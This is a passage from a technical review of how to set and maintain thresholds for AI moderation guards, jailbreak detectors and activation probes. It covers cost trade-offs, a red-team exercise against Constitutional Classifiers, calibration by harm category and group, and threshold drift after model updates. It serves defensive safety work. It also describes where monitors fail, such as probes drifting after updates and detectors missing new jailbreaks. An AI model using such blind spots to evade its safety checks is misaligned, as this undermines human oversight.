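| Sentence embeddings | 0.828 | 0.717 | 18.7% | 52.7% |
| Learned combination of detectors | 0.802 | 0.736 | 2.2% | 55.2% |
| Switching between two detectors | 0.784 | 0.716 | 0% | 50.4% |
| Word frequencies | 0.673 | 0.496 | 11.1% | 40.1% |

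Akinrele and Gowda trained two small language models, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, as classifiers. DeBERTa has the best macro-F1 by a small margin, but at the 1% limit it catches far fewer attacks than RoBERTa with the rule-based score. The word-frequency model ranks prompts much worse than either combined detector, yet it catches more attacks than both at the 1% limit. At 10% it catches the fewest, so the choice between them depends on the limit.

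The most extreme case is less reliable than it looks. On test prompts from the same sources as the training data, the switching detector had an AUROC of 0.91 but zero recall at the 1% false-alarm limit. That test set contains only 40 harmless prompts, so the limit permits no false alarms, and one harmless prompt with a very high score can reduce recall to zero. The result in the table is based on 384 harmless prompts, so the limit permits three false alarms.

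An operator with a strict budget should therefore compare guards at that budget, on enough harmless traffic to measure it.

### Which moderator is cheapest

Hu used the cost formula to find the best of the general-purpose models at five levels of prevalence, from 1% to 50%, treating a miss as equally bad as a false alarm, 5 times as bad, or 10 times as bad. OLMo-2-7B, which rarely flags anything, is best in five of the 15 combinations, all with a low share of harmful content. Qwen2.5-32B is best in nine. Gemma-2-9B, which has the lowest miss rate, is best only when half the content is harmful and a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm.

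The map leaves out two further options, having no moderator and blocking everything. They cost $\pi\lambda$ and $1-\pi$. Adding them changes the picture:

| Harmful share | Cost ratio | Cheapest model | Its cost | No moderator | Blocking everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.102 | 0.010 | 0.99 |
| 1% | 10 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.151 | 0.100 | 0.99 |
| 10% | 1 | OLMo-2-7B | 0.142 | 0.100 | 0.90 |
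| 5% | 5 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.198 | 0.250 | 0.95 |
| 25% | 10 | Qwen2.5-32B | 0.357 | 2.500 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 10 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.511 | 5.000 | 0.50 |

In all five combinations that OLMo wins, having no moderator would result in a lower loss. OLMo wrongly flags 9.8% of harmless content, and when harm is rare those false alarms outweigh the harm it prevents. In the one combination that Gemma wins, blocking everything results in a very slightly lower loss. Running one of these models as it stands is worthwhile only in the combinations that Qwen2.5-32B wins.

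The comparison uses each model's written verdict, in effect a threshold of 0.5. Hu's conclusion that the choice of model determines the balance between false alarms and misses holds only if the threshold stays fixed. At 1% prevalence, a much higher threshold might make Qwen2.5-32B worth running too. Guards built for the task start with a lower expected loss. With the error rates that Hu measured for Llama Guard 3 on six of the seven benchmarks, the expected loss at 1% prevalence is 0.082 when a miss counts 10 times as much as a false alarm, somewhat below the 0.100 for no moderator.

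### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

The best-documented production case uses a budget to set the threshold. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the maker of Claude, built classifiers to stop people from extracting information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A language model generates the training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. One classifier checks the user's input, and another scores the reply after every token and stops it as soon as a score passes the threshold.

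If a system stops a reply at the first token that scores above the threshold, only the reply's highest score determines whether it is blocked. A long harmless reply has more chances to cross the threshold than a short one, so the operator has to measure the false-alarm rate on whole conversations rather than on single tokens.

Anthropic set the first version's thresholds to prioritize robustness. It invited 405 people to break the system, and they spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying. None found a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that got detailed answers to all ten test questions. However, the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, which made it unusable as a product.

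For the next version, the team trained smaller classifiers on a list of rules about chemical weapons, with many more examples of harmless content. They then tried combinations of the input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks while meeting three limits:

- at most 0.5 percentage points more false alarms than the unguarded model on longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations
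- at most 5% false alarms on single messages from WildChat
- at most 5 percentage points more false alarms on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

The limits apply to the whole system, because two classifiers that each wrongly stop 0.5% of conversations could together stop 1%.

The new classifiers raised the refusal rate on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations. Nearly all of these were probably false alarms, since few people ask about chemical weapons. The classifiers cut jailbreak success from 86% to under 5% and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

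The budget carried over well from public conversations to Anthropic's own traffic, unlike the thresholds of the injection detectors that Biswas tested. However, Sharma and colleagues note that false alarms rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than they did on average.

The jailbreak figure may make this version look slightly better than it is. The 5,681 test attempts used techniques absent from the training data, but they are part of the jailbreak dataset that the team used to choose the thresholds. The attempts were also automated, and the people who attacked the first version never attacked this one.

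Moving the thresholds can't explain the whole improvement. When the team trained classifiers with the new method on the first version's rules, the false-alarm rate fell to about 1.74%, and fewer of the earlier attackers' prompts succeeded than against the first version. Moving a threshold lowers one kind of error only by raising the other, so a drop in both has to come from better classifiers.

A budget was probably the only practical method here. If helping someone make a chemical weapon is 10,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless conversation, the cost rule gives a threshold of 0.0001. Checking whether one in 10,000 messages with that score is really harmful would take an enormous labelled sample. The costs can still serve as a rough check afterwards. The classifiers prevented at least 81 of every 100 jailbreak attempts, at the price of 0.38 extra refusals per 100 conversations. Even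 if only one conversation in a million were such an attempt, they would be worth having if a success were about 4,700 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. (A later section describes the 2026 successor.)

### Advice from OpenAI, Google and Meta

Anthropic could tune its thresholds on its own traffic and attacks. Developers who use another company's classifier get general advice and few numbers.

OpenAI suggests starting with the yes-or-no flag that its moderation service returns, then using the category scores for logging or for sending content to reviewers. In its guide, OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy and not to block content automatically based on them. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) gives the area under the precision-recall curve for each category, from 0.637 to 0.950, but no accompanying thresholds or error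 rates. In a developer forum thread, *Understanding category_scores moderation values*, one user asks whether to allow an image that the service flagged with a score below 50%. Another replies that OpenAI should return its flagging threshold with each result so that developers needn't guess it.

Google gives more practical guidance for Model Armor, its hosted filter, which has three settings instead of numerical thresholds. "High" flags only near-certain violations, "Medium and above" flags more, and "Low and above" flags anything slightly suspicious. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* rates their false-alarm risk as very low, moderate and high, respectively, but gives no figures. It recommends starting with "High" for hate speech and harassment and "Medium" for prompt injection, and it warns against "Low" for general content. It also advises developers to run the filter in a mode that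 logs violations without blocking, and to test it on representative traffic, before turning on blocking. This is the budget method with three possible thresholds, and the trial period supplies the sample of real traffic it needs.

Meta leaves the choice to the developer. In its description of Llama Guard 3, reproduced on Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page, Meta says that users can apply a threshold to the score. ctdfuji's *How to get the probability score from Llama-Guard* quotes a similar passage about Llama Guard that mentions "a desired threshold". Neither passage includes a recommended value.

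The Llama Guard 4 model card on NVIDIA's site reports results only for the written verdict. On Meta's own English test set, the guard caught 69% of harmful replies and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones, with an F1 of 61%. Those figures imply that about 16% of the test replies were harmful and that 55% of the flags were correct. If only 1% of a product's replies were harmful, about 6% of the flags would be correct. To keep false alarms to 1%, a developer would have to read the token probabilities and find the threshold on their own traffic.

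## Calibration and thresholds for separate harm categories

Many products have to distinguish between kinds of harm, because a message about suicide calls for a different response from a request for malware. Guard models produce category scores in three ways, and each gives the probability of a different event.

### What a category score means

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the original classifier behind OpenAI's moderation service, a small GPT model with its last layer replaced by eight separate outputs. Each output gives the probability that the text violates one category. The eight probabilities needn't add up to 1, so a threat against an ethnic group can score high for both hate and violence.

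In some guards with many outputs, categories share a probability distribution. *PGuard* (2026), from Alibaba, sorts 29 categories into nine groups, and the scores within each group sum to 1. A text that clearly violates two categories in the same group may therefore get only about 0.5 for each.

ShieldGemma answers a separate question for each harm category. Its score for hate speech, for example, is the probability that it answers "Yes" when asked whether the text violates the hate speech policy. The scores for different categories needn't add up to 1. Each category requires another run of the model, although *ShieldGemma 2* recommends caching the part of the input that the questions share. The categories can still overlap. When Google put its questions to GPT-4, the model also classified 76% of the hate speech examples as harassment, according to *ShieldGemma*.

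**A category named after the verdict.** Llama Guard writes "unsafe" first and the category codes afterwards, so the probability of a code is conditional on the verdict. To get the probability that the guard calls a text unsafe and names category $c$, one has to multiply:

$$p(\text{unsafe},\, c \mid x) = p(\text{unsafe} \mid x) \times p(c \mid \text{unsafe},\, x).$$

Suppose a message has a harm score of 0.10, and the guard would name self-harm with probability 0.95 after writing "unsafe". The guard's probability for self-harm is the product of the two, 0.095, so using 0.95 would overstate it tenfold.

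When Llama Guard outputs "safe", it doesn't generate any category codes. A developer can insert "unsafe" and read the code probabilities anyway, but that word never followed a safe text in training, so there is little reason to trust them. Also, because the model outputs the codes as a list, the probability of the first code is the probability that the model lists that category first, not the probability that the text violates it. Prompting Llama Guard with one category at a time avoids both problems.

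### Why one threshold misfires

If every category's scores were calibrated on the operator's own traffic, only differences in the harm from missed content and false flags would justify different thresholds. A developer in the forum thread *Understanding category_scores moderation values* considers zero tolerance for sexual content involving minors and more leniency for other sexual or violent content. With those priorities, sexual content involving minors would get the lowest threshold, because missing it would do the most harm relative to a false flag.

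Scores are rarely calibrated that well, and when they aren't, prevalence also matters. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) collects the shares of four kinds of harm in WildChat, which differ by a factor of more than 100. The table adds two calculations. The first corrects a score of 0.90 for prevalence, given a classifier calibrated on data that was half harmful. The second assumes 90% recall and a 1% false-alarm rate in every category.

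| Category | Share of WildChat | A score of 0.90 becomes | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 5.93% | 0.36 | 85% |
| Violence and extremism | 0.79% | 0.067 | 42% |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.14% | 0.012 | 11% |
| Self-harm | 0.05% | 0.0045 | 4% |

The same threshold on the uncorrected scores would produce mostly correct flags for sexual content and almost entirely wrong ones for self-harm.

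Categories also differ in how much labelled data they have. Inan and colleagues' dataset for Llama Guard contains 3,915 prompts about criminal planning and 89 about self-harm. They kept a quarter of the data for evaluation, or about 22 self-harm prompts. If a classifier caught 18 of those 22, its true recall could plausibly be between 61% and 93%. A classifier doesn't necessarily perform worse on categories with fewer examples. Llama Guard's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.842 for self-harm prompts and 0.692 for sexual content, which had three times as many examples.

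Label quality is hard to check when a category is rare, because annotators who marked every text as harmless would still agree with an auditor almost always. Markov and colleagues therefore audited each category separately. They drew ten texts that annotators had labelled harmful and ten that the model scored above 0.5, then computed the annotators' F1 against the auditor's labels.

### How false alarms add up

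Suppose a guard has twelve categories, each with a threshold that flags 1% of harmless items. If the errors are independent, the share of harmless items flagged in at least one category is

$$1 - 0.99^{12} = 11.4\%.$$

Correlation between categories can make the combined false-alarm rate much lower than it would be under independence, but only slightly higher. With twelve categories that each flag 1% of harmless items, the combined rate is 1% if they all flag the same items and 12% if no item triggers two categories. Real guards probably fall in between, since a crime novel may be flagged for violence, hate and illegal advice at once. For example, if half of each category's false alarms fall on the same 0.5% of harmless items and the rest are independent, the combined rate is 6.3%.

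To keep the total below 1% whatever the correlation, the operator can allow each of the 12 categories 1%/12, or about 0.083%. The shares needn't be equal, and it makes sense to give larger ones to categories in which a miss is especially harmful.

False positives still accumulate across categories when the overall score is the highest category score, because the maximum crosses a threshold whenever any category does. ShieldGemma's overall score and the wrapper in *openai moderation guardrail* both use this maximum. PGuard's 29 categories together stopped between 3.7% and 5.1% of harmless text prompts, depending on the version, although the average category can account for as little as 0.13% to 0.17%.

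The number of false alarms also depends on what the operator regards as one. If a guard flags hate speech as harassment, that is a mistake for a product that sends a tailored warning, but not for one that only blocks the message. Inan and colleagues describe a test for each situation, one that counts harmful items from other categories as negatives and one that drops them. Dropping them can make a classifier look better than it is because it removes the hardest negatives.

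### Measurements by category

Markov and colleagues reported areas under the precision-recall curve on their public test set from 0.61 for graphic violence to 0.97 for sexual content. Training data from real traffic greatly improved results for rare harms. On OpenAI's own traffic, the area for self-harm rose from 0.06 with public training data alone to 0.62 with synthetic examples and 60,000 labelled production texts added.

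The current service has 13 categories, and every subcategory has a lower figure than its parent category. OpenAI reports 0.832 for harassment but 0.637 for threatening harassment, and 0.841 for self-harm but 0.673 for self-harm instructions. Some of this gap may come from the subcategories being rarer rather than from worse ranking, because the measure falls when a smaller share of the examples is harmful.

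OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* (2024) says that the scores now represent the probability of a violation more accurately, but it gives no calibration error. According to OpenAI's guide, if a developer submits an image without text, the service returns 0 for text-only categories, such as sexual content involving minors. That zero means the service did not check the image for that harm, so it isn't a probability.

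Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026), in *BELLS-O*, tested 24 moderation systems on 300 harmless prompts and 100 harmful prompts in each of 11 categories. These are some of the detection rates:

| System | All harms | Hate speech | Manipulation | Privacy | Self-harm | Sexual content |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 95% | 85% | 93% | 93% | 91% | 100% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93% | 83% | 94% | 93% | 81% | 99% |
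| WildGuard | 93% | 83% | 91% | 92% | 82% | 98% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 74% | 76% | 38% | 46% | 87% | 68% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 70% | 42% | 50% | 69% | 64% | 80% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18% | 3% | 2% | 0% | 36% | 4% |

None of these six flagged more than 2.3% of the harmless prompts. With 100 prompts per category, a detection rate of 91% has a 95% interval of 84% to 95%, so small differences between detection rates could be due to chance.

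OpenAI's policy has no category for manipulation or privacy, which probably explains its low figures in those two categories. ShieldGemma's policy covers both hate speech and sexual content, so a narrow policy can't explain why it missed nearly all of each. It flagged no harmless prompts, so a lower threshold might have helped. However, the harmless prompts were chosen to be unambiguous, so the test can't show how many borderline harmless prompts a lower threshold would wrongly flag.

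PGuard's developers set a separate threshold for each of the 29 categories on held-out data. For text prompts, one version's thresholds range from 10% to 74%. The values don't carry over between models; across PGuard's twelve versions, the threshold for abuse and exploitation of minors ranges from 30% to 76%.

Some of the published thresholds may not be the best available. None is below 10%, and 24 of the 29 thresholds for prompts with images in that version are exactly 10%, probably because 10% was the lowest value searched.

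These studies report ranking, detection rates or thresholds, but not calibration. Research on guard models seems to include almost no measurements of calibration error by harm category. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025), which tests small classifiers on a model's activations, comes close, but it reports only overall calibration error and gives just accuracy for each type of harm. The published figures don't show whether a score of 0.7 means the same probability of harm for self-harm as for fraud, even within one guard.

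### Estimating corrections for rare harms

The lack of figures is understandable, since an operator would have to label about 200,000 random messages to find 100 about self-harm if these made up 0.05% of traffic. Markov and colleagues' random sample appears to have contained about 6,000 texts, of which 0.09%, or roughly five, concerned self-harm. They put the share at 0.04% elsewhere in the paper, but a twofold difference is unsurprising with counts this small. The share rose to 1.85% when they instead chose texts partly for high or uncertain scores.

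Severity levels divide the examples further. *BingoGuard* (2025) defines separate levels for each of 11 harm topics, and its test set has 988 labelled examples, or about 90 per topic before they are split by level.

False-alarm rates are easier to measure, because the same harmless messages can test every category. But dividing an overall limit of 1% equally among twelve categories allows each only about 0.083%, or about eight false alarms in 10,000 harmless messages. A count of eight is compatible with a true rate anywhere from less than half that limit to nearly double it.

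The simplest remedy is pooling, which means fitting one correction to several related categories, such as hate and hateful threats. It works if the guard errs in the same way on all of them. A less drastic option is to shrink each category's correction towards a shared one. If $b$ is the shift in log-odds fitted to all categories together and $b_c$ the shift fitted to category $c$ alone, the operator uses

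$$b_c^{*} = w_c\, b_c + (1-w_c)\, b, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c}{n_c + k},$$

where $n_c$ is the number of harmful examples in the category. The constant $k$ is the number at which the category's own data and the shared value count equally, and cross-validation can help choose it.

Suppose the shared shift is −1, a category's own shift is −3, and $k$ is 40. With 10 examples, the category gets a shift of −1.4, which turns a score of 0.50 into 0.20. With 400 examples, it gets a shift of −2.8, which turns the same score into 0.06. The operator can keep the same slope for all categories, since a difference in prevalence alone requires only a shift.

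### Multicalibration

Pooling and shrinkage treat categories as separate lists, but an operator may also want calibrated scores for Spanish messages, long messages and messages about medicine, and these groups overlap. Multicalibration requires calibration within all of them at once. For every group $G$ and every score $s$, about a share $s$ of the group's items with that score must be harmful:

$$P(\text{harmful} \mid \text{score} = s,\ x \in G) \approx s.$$

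*Multicalibration for Confidence Scoring in LLMs* (2024) credits multicalibration to Hébert-Johnson and colleagues and describes how to achieve it by repeated correction. The procedure finds a group and score level where the average score differs from the share of positives, shifts those scores by the difference, and repeats. One correction can upset another because the groups overlap, but the procedure still ends. If the affected items make up a share $\mu$ of the data and their scores are off by $\Delta$ on average, the shift lowers the Brier score by $\mu\Delta^2$. The Brier score can't fall below zero, so only a limited number of sizeable corrections is possible.

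The same expression shows why small groups get weak protection. Suppose the developer stops once no correction would lower the Brier score by more than 0.0001. If a group's items at one score level make up 10% of the data, their scores can be off by at most 0.03 on average. If they make up only 0.4%, the limit rises to 0.16.

Groups must also be recognisable from the text. "Messages that mention self-harm" is a usable group, but "messages that violate the self-harm policy" is not, because every message in it is harmful by definition, so assigning a message to the group would already require classifying it as harmful.

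### Calibration across groups of people

A moderation classifier can also make more errors on text about some groups of people. An early version of OpenAI's classifier confidently labelled the phrase "black women" as hateful. Markov and colleagues added 69,000 synthetic examples that apply insults such as "selfish" either to a demographic group, which is hateful, or to an object such as a blanket, which is harmless. The examples reduced the bias but did not remove it.

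In *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention*, Surana (2026) measured calibration by group for a small toxicity classifier trained on 160,000 online news comments. The classifier's expected calibration error (ECE) was 1.3% over the whole test set.

| Comments that mention | Number | ECE | Extra errors, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| No identity group | 18,217 | 1.0% | – |
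| Women | 566 | 3.9% | 3.6 |
| Muslims | 247 | 7.1% | 9.3 |
| White people | 276 | 8.7% | 19.9 |
| Black people | 146 | 9.5% | 16.7 |
| Jews | 83 | 14.4% | 11.6 |

Surana concludes that the classifier is significantly miscalibrated on every identity group. The error rates show a serious problem, but the ECE figures probably exaggerate it because Surana sorted as few as 83 comments into 15 bins. The confidence intervals don't remove this bias, since resampling a small group tends to inflate ECE further. In most groups, the measured gap lies near the bottom of its interval, as one would expect if resampling had inflated the ECE.

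The groups are based on whom a comment mentions, not who wrote it, so they can't show whether the classifier makes more mistakes on a particular dialect. To test that, researchers would need texts labelled by dialect, ideally including pairs with the same meaning in two dialects.

Separate thresholds for each group did little to reduce the gaps in error rates. The gap fell only from 19.9 to 19.7 percentage points for comments mentioning white people, and it grew from 9.3 to 11.2 for comments mentioning Muslims. This is probably because the classifier ranks comments poorly within the groups. AUROC was 0.94 overall but 0.76 on comments mentioning white people, and changing a threshold doesn't change the ranking. Temperature scaling didn't help either, because the best temperature for the data as a whole was 1, which leaves the scores unchanged.

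Changing the training involved trade-offs. Giving more weight to rare groups improved how well the classifier ranked identity comments relative to other comments, but widened the calibration gap for comments mentioning white people from 7.7 to 23.2 points. Training that focuses on the group with the highest loss removed the significant calibration gaps, but largely by making scores worse for all comments. ECE on comments that mention no identity group rose from 1.0% to 11.8%.

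## Keeping a threshold valid when the model is updated

After a model is updated, a threshold that gave 1% false alarms on the old version can give a very different rate on the new one, even if the new version ranks prompts just as well.

### Same ranking, different errors

Suppose a classifier scores seven prompts, and the operator flags those with log-odds of at least 0, equivalent to a harm score of at least 0.5. An update then adds 2 to every prompt's log-odds.

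| Prompt | Log-odds before | Log-odds after |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless 1 | −4.0 | −2.0 |
| Harmless 2 | −1.5 | 0.5 |
| Harmless 3 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| Harmless 4 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Harmful 1 | −1.2 | 0.8 |
| Harmful 2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Harmful 3 | 3.0 | 5.0 |

Before the update, the classifier flags no harmless prompts and misses one harmful one. Afterwards, it flags three of the four harmless prompts and misses no harmful ones. AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the prompts hasn't changed. Raising the threshold to 2 would restore the original decisions.

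Strict false-alarm limits are especially sensitive to shifts in scores after a model update. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, a threshold set for a 1% false-alarm rate lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean. An upward shift of one standard deviation raises the rate to 9.2%, about nine times the target. With a 5% target, the same shift raises it to 26%, about five times the target. An equal downward shift cuts the 1% rate to 0.04%, and the classifier misses more harmful prompts.

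### Frozen probes under 16 updates

Probes are particularly vulnerable to this problem because they take the main model's activations as input, and those change whenever the model does. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained linear probes to detect harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of a separate set of harmless ones. They then replaced the language model with another public release of the same size, without changing the probe or threshold. They tested 16 updates, two of which they also tested on a second dataset, for a total of 18 cases.

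They counted a threshold as too strict if the false-alarm rate at least doubled, and too lenient if it fell by half or more. Ten of the 18 became too strict, one became too lenient and seven stayed within those limits. These are six of the cases:

| Update | False-alarm rate multiplied by | Recall | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat model | 17.4 | 39.6% → 79.1% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
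| Gemma-2-9B, base to chat model | 6.8 | 41.3% → 68.1% | 0.920 → 0.921 |
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, base models | 3.2 | 42.0% → 57.0% | 0.916 → 0.916 |
| Llama-3-8B to 3.1, chat models | 2.3 | 77.3% → 83.9% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| OLMo-2-7B, last training stage | 1.06 | 83.1% → 83.5% | 0.986 → 0.986 |
| Mistral-7B chat model, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.055 | 73.8% → 36.5% | 0.978 → 0.973 |

In the first row, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, the largest rise in the study. The table's factor is slightly higher than the ratio of those rates because it averages the ratios from many random splits of the data. AUROC fell by 0.0058, the largest change in any case. In the last row, the probe's recall fell by half while AUROC barely changed.

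Eight of the nine thresholds failed in the study's first phase, and three of nine failed in the second. Most first-phase updates turned a base model into a chat model, while most second-phase updates started from a model already trained for chat. Shire and Kim warn against attributing the difference in failure rates to the kind of update, because the prompt format also changed. First-phase models received raw text, while chat models in the second phase received their usual chat format.

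The second phase is probably closer to what most deployers face, since few products switch from a base model to a chat model. One of its three failures came from such a switch. The other two came from the remaining eight updates, and one of those two updates, Llama-3 to 3.1, also changed the chat format. Eight updates are too few to establish a typical failure rate, but two failures among them are enough to justify a check after every update.

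Even brief fine-tuning can move a classifier's false-alarm rate away from its target. Shire and Kim trained Mistral-7B on one general dataset and two safety datasets. The safety datasets moved the rate five to seven times as far from its target as the general dataset did, measured on a logarithmic scale. The error was already at its largest after 25 training steps. They ran each kind of training only once, so the exact ratios are uncertain. By contrast, moving Mistral-7B to a different type of graphics processor changed the false-alarm rate by less than 0.3%.

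Updating a model can also worsen a probe's ranking of inputs. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, counted a probe as stale if its AUROC fell by at least 0.05 or ended below 0.70. Storing the model's weights at lower precision caused a drop of that size in 1.9% of tests, while fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%, depending on the method. An AUROC check is therefore still worth running, although Duan's criteria would have flagged none of the 18 cases above.

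### Checking the false-alarm rate without new labels

After an update, a deployer can run stored harmless prompts through the new model and count how many score at or above the old threshold. The prompts need no new labels, because updating the model doesn't change whether they are harmful.

Shire and Kim also tested an estimate that uses all the stored prompts' scores instead of only those above the threshold. It treats the scores as a bell curve and compares the share of the curve above the threshold $T$ before and after the update:

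$$G = \frac{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{1-\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)}.$$

Here $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$ are the mean and standard deviation before the update, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$ are those after it, and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The check raises an alarm if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5.

Suppose that before the update the scores had a mean of −4 and a standard deviation of 1, and a threshold of −1.67 gave 1% false alarms. If the update moves the mean to −3.5 and the standard deviation to 1.2, the estimated false-alarm rate rises to 6.4%. If only the mean had moved, it would be 3.4%, so the change in spread matters too.

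Several checks were compared on 156 combinations of first-phase cases and model layers. "Damaged" means that the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved.

| Check | Damaged combinations caught | Undamaged combinations cleared |
|---|---|---|
| Rule based on AUROC | 1.9% | 100% |
| Estimate from mean and spread | 91.8% | 89.8% |
| Direct count above the threshold | 93.6% | 88.6% |
| Test for any change in the score distribution | 96.6% | 54.3% |

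The direct count did about as well as the estimate, so a deployer with a reasonable number of stored prompts loses little by counting. The test for any change detected the most damage but also flagged nearly half of the undamaged combinations, so it is a poor trigger for repairs.

The result depends on which harmless prompts the deployer stored. When Phi-3.5-mini replaced Phi-3-mini, the false-alarm rate on general harmless prompts rose by only 17%, but the probe flagged XSTest's harmless prompts, which resemble harmful ones, 2.2 times as often as before. A deployer who wants to avoid blocking such prompts should test them separately.

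A check on harmless prompts also can't measure recall. Shire and Kim trained some updates to weaken detection of one harm category, and a few of these passed both the AUROC rule and the estimate. A check on 47 to 99 labelled harmful prompts per category revealed the loss in every such case. Shire and Kim designed this check after seeing those results, so it still needs an independent test.

### Re-setting the threshold

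If the false-alarm rate has changed, the deployer can rescore the same harmless prompts with the new model and choose a threshold that meets the target rate. In the nine first-phase cases, this brought the average false-alarm rate to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. The new threshold can miss the target if the stored prompts are contaminated, so deployers should control who can edit them.

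Resetting the threshold after an update doesn't restore the old recall. In the case with the largest rise, recall went from 39.6% before the update to 79.1% after it with the old threshold, then fell to 35.1% with the new threshold. Most of the apparent gain in detection came because the old threshold was too low for the new scores.

A deployer without stored prompts could use live traffic and set the new threshold to flag the same share of messages as before. This works only while the share of harmful messages stays the same. In the study, when that share rose from 1% to 5%, false alarms fell to between 12% and 31% of their target and recall fell to between 21% and 32%, because the additional harmful messages were among the highest scoring and pushed the threshold up.

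Another repair keeps the threshold and maps the new model's activations back onto the old model's. Duan found that this repaired the rankings produced by all 111 stale probes that needed it. But Shire and Kim found that it often left the false-alarm rate wrong. With one common way of fitting the map, the rate missed its target by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 tests. A deployer who repairs a probe this way still has to measure its false-alarm rate.

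### Text-reading guards over time

A guard that reads only text gives the same text the same score after the chatbot changes, but it can still become outdated as the inputs change. Piet, Chow and colleagues (*JailbreaksOverTime*, 2025) trained a detector on one month of data and tested it on jailbreaks and ordinary prompts from the following nine months of 2023. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. Retraining every week on the detector's own verdicts cut the miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. This works when attacks change gradually, but Piet and colleagues note that it fails on completely new ones.

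Checking harmless prompts would not detect this kind of decline, because their scores stay the same when the guard is unchanged. Sandoval and Topcu (2026) point out in *Regime-Conditional Verification* that the share of traffic the guard blocks is no better as a warning, because it does not include missed harm. They trained probes to estimate how likely each of Llama Guard 3's verdicts was to be wrong, and monitored for a rise in likely errors. The monitor detected all ten new harm categories they added to the traffic, but typically only when a category made up 11.5% of the traffic. Most harms make up a far smaller share of real traffic, so the monitor might never detect a rarer one.

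In tests on toxic comments, Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) found in *DriftGuard* that monitors for particular risks detected changes that a measure of overall text change missed. Updating the classifier on difficult recent examples raised recall on later comments from 84.5% to 87.8%. But one of the monitors used the true labels to count misses, so in live use a deployer would have to wait for human reviews or find a substitute.

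### New versions of the guard itself

Replacing a text-reading guard with a new version changes its scores directly. The new version may also use different harm categories, as successive Llama Guard releases have done. In that case, choosing a new threshold can restore the false-alarm rate, but the guard may no longer detect the same kinds of harm.

The provider of a hosted classifier may update the model. OpenAI says it plans to upgrade its moderation model continuously, and that policies based on category scores may need recalibration. OpenAI's *Moderations* reference page lists a dated model name and another that always points to the latest version. A developer who uses the dated name can at least record which model produced a score. Google's text moderation service also has two versions, and Google Cloud's *Cloud Natural Language v2 API* page says that callers get version 1 unless they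 request version 2.

Providers sometimes change their models with little or no warning. A user in the forum thread *Moderation Model Changed* quotes an OpenAI notice announcing an update for the following day. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tracked OpenAI's moderation service and several chatbots over one summer, and found both announced and unannounced changes in how these systems moderated content. According to OpenAI's *Moderation API returning incorrect scores* (2023), the moderation service also gave wrong scores for about a day until the company restored an earlier version. Running a few hundred fixed prompts every day could reveal such a fault.

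*Bye Bye Perspective API* (2026) reports that Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier, was retrained without notice or recorded versions, which made scores from different times incomparable. It also reports that nobody can recover or verify those scores now that the service has shut down.

A developer who controls the guard can let users keep their thresholds when the model is updated. *Full-range Binary Classifier Calibration for Stable Model Updates in Production* (Berlin, 2026) describes a method from Cisco that uses only harmless samples to convert each release's raw scores to a fixed scale. On that scale, 1% of harmless items score 0.3 or higher, 0.1% score 0.5 or higher, and 0.01% score 0.7 or higher. A user who blocks at 0.5 can therefore keep that threshold when a new release comes out. The converted scores no longer estimate the probability of harm, so they don't suit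 the cost rule.

Berlin tested the conversion on credit-card transactions. On new data, a target false-alarm rate of 0.1% gave an actual rate of 0.1005%, and a target of 0.01% gave 0.0093%, though the second figure is based on only 13 false alarms. The main test used a single fraud detector, so it shows that the conversion works on new data from the same source but not that it keeps working across successive releases of a text guard.

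Cisco's release process adds a trial period. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company deploys each new guard version alongside the old one and never edits a version already in use. The new version first scores stored prompts, then runs on live traffic without blocking anything. Before moving customers over, the team compares false alarms at the chosen threshold, recall and the share of items flagged. Customers can return to the old version if something goes wrong. The paper gives no error rates from actual releases, so how often these checks stop a bad release is unknown from its evidence.

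### What to store

Old scores alone are not enough to re-check a threshold, because the deployer has to run the same texts through the new version.

| What to store | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Harmless texts from the traffic used to set the threshold | Measuring false alarms and re-setting the threshold |
| Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones | Detecting new over-blocking |
| Labelled harmful texts for each category | Measuring recall |
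| Old scores at full precision | Estimating how the mean and spread have moved |
| The threshold and its target error rates | Deciding whether a change matters |
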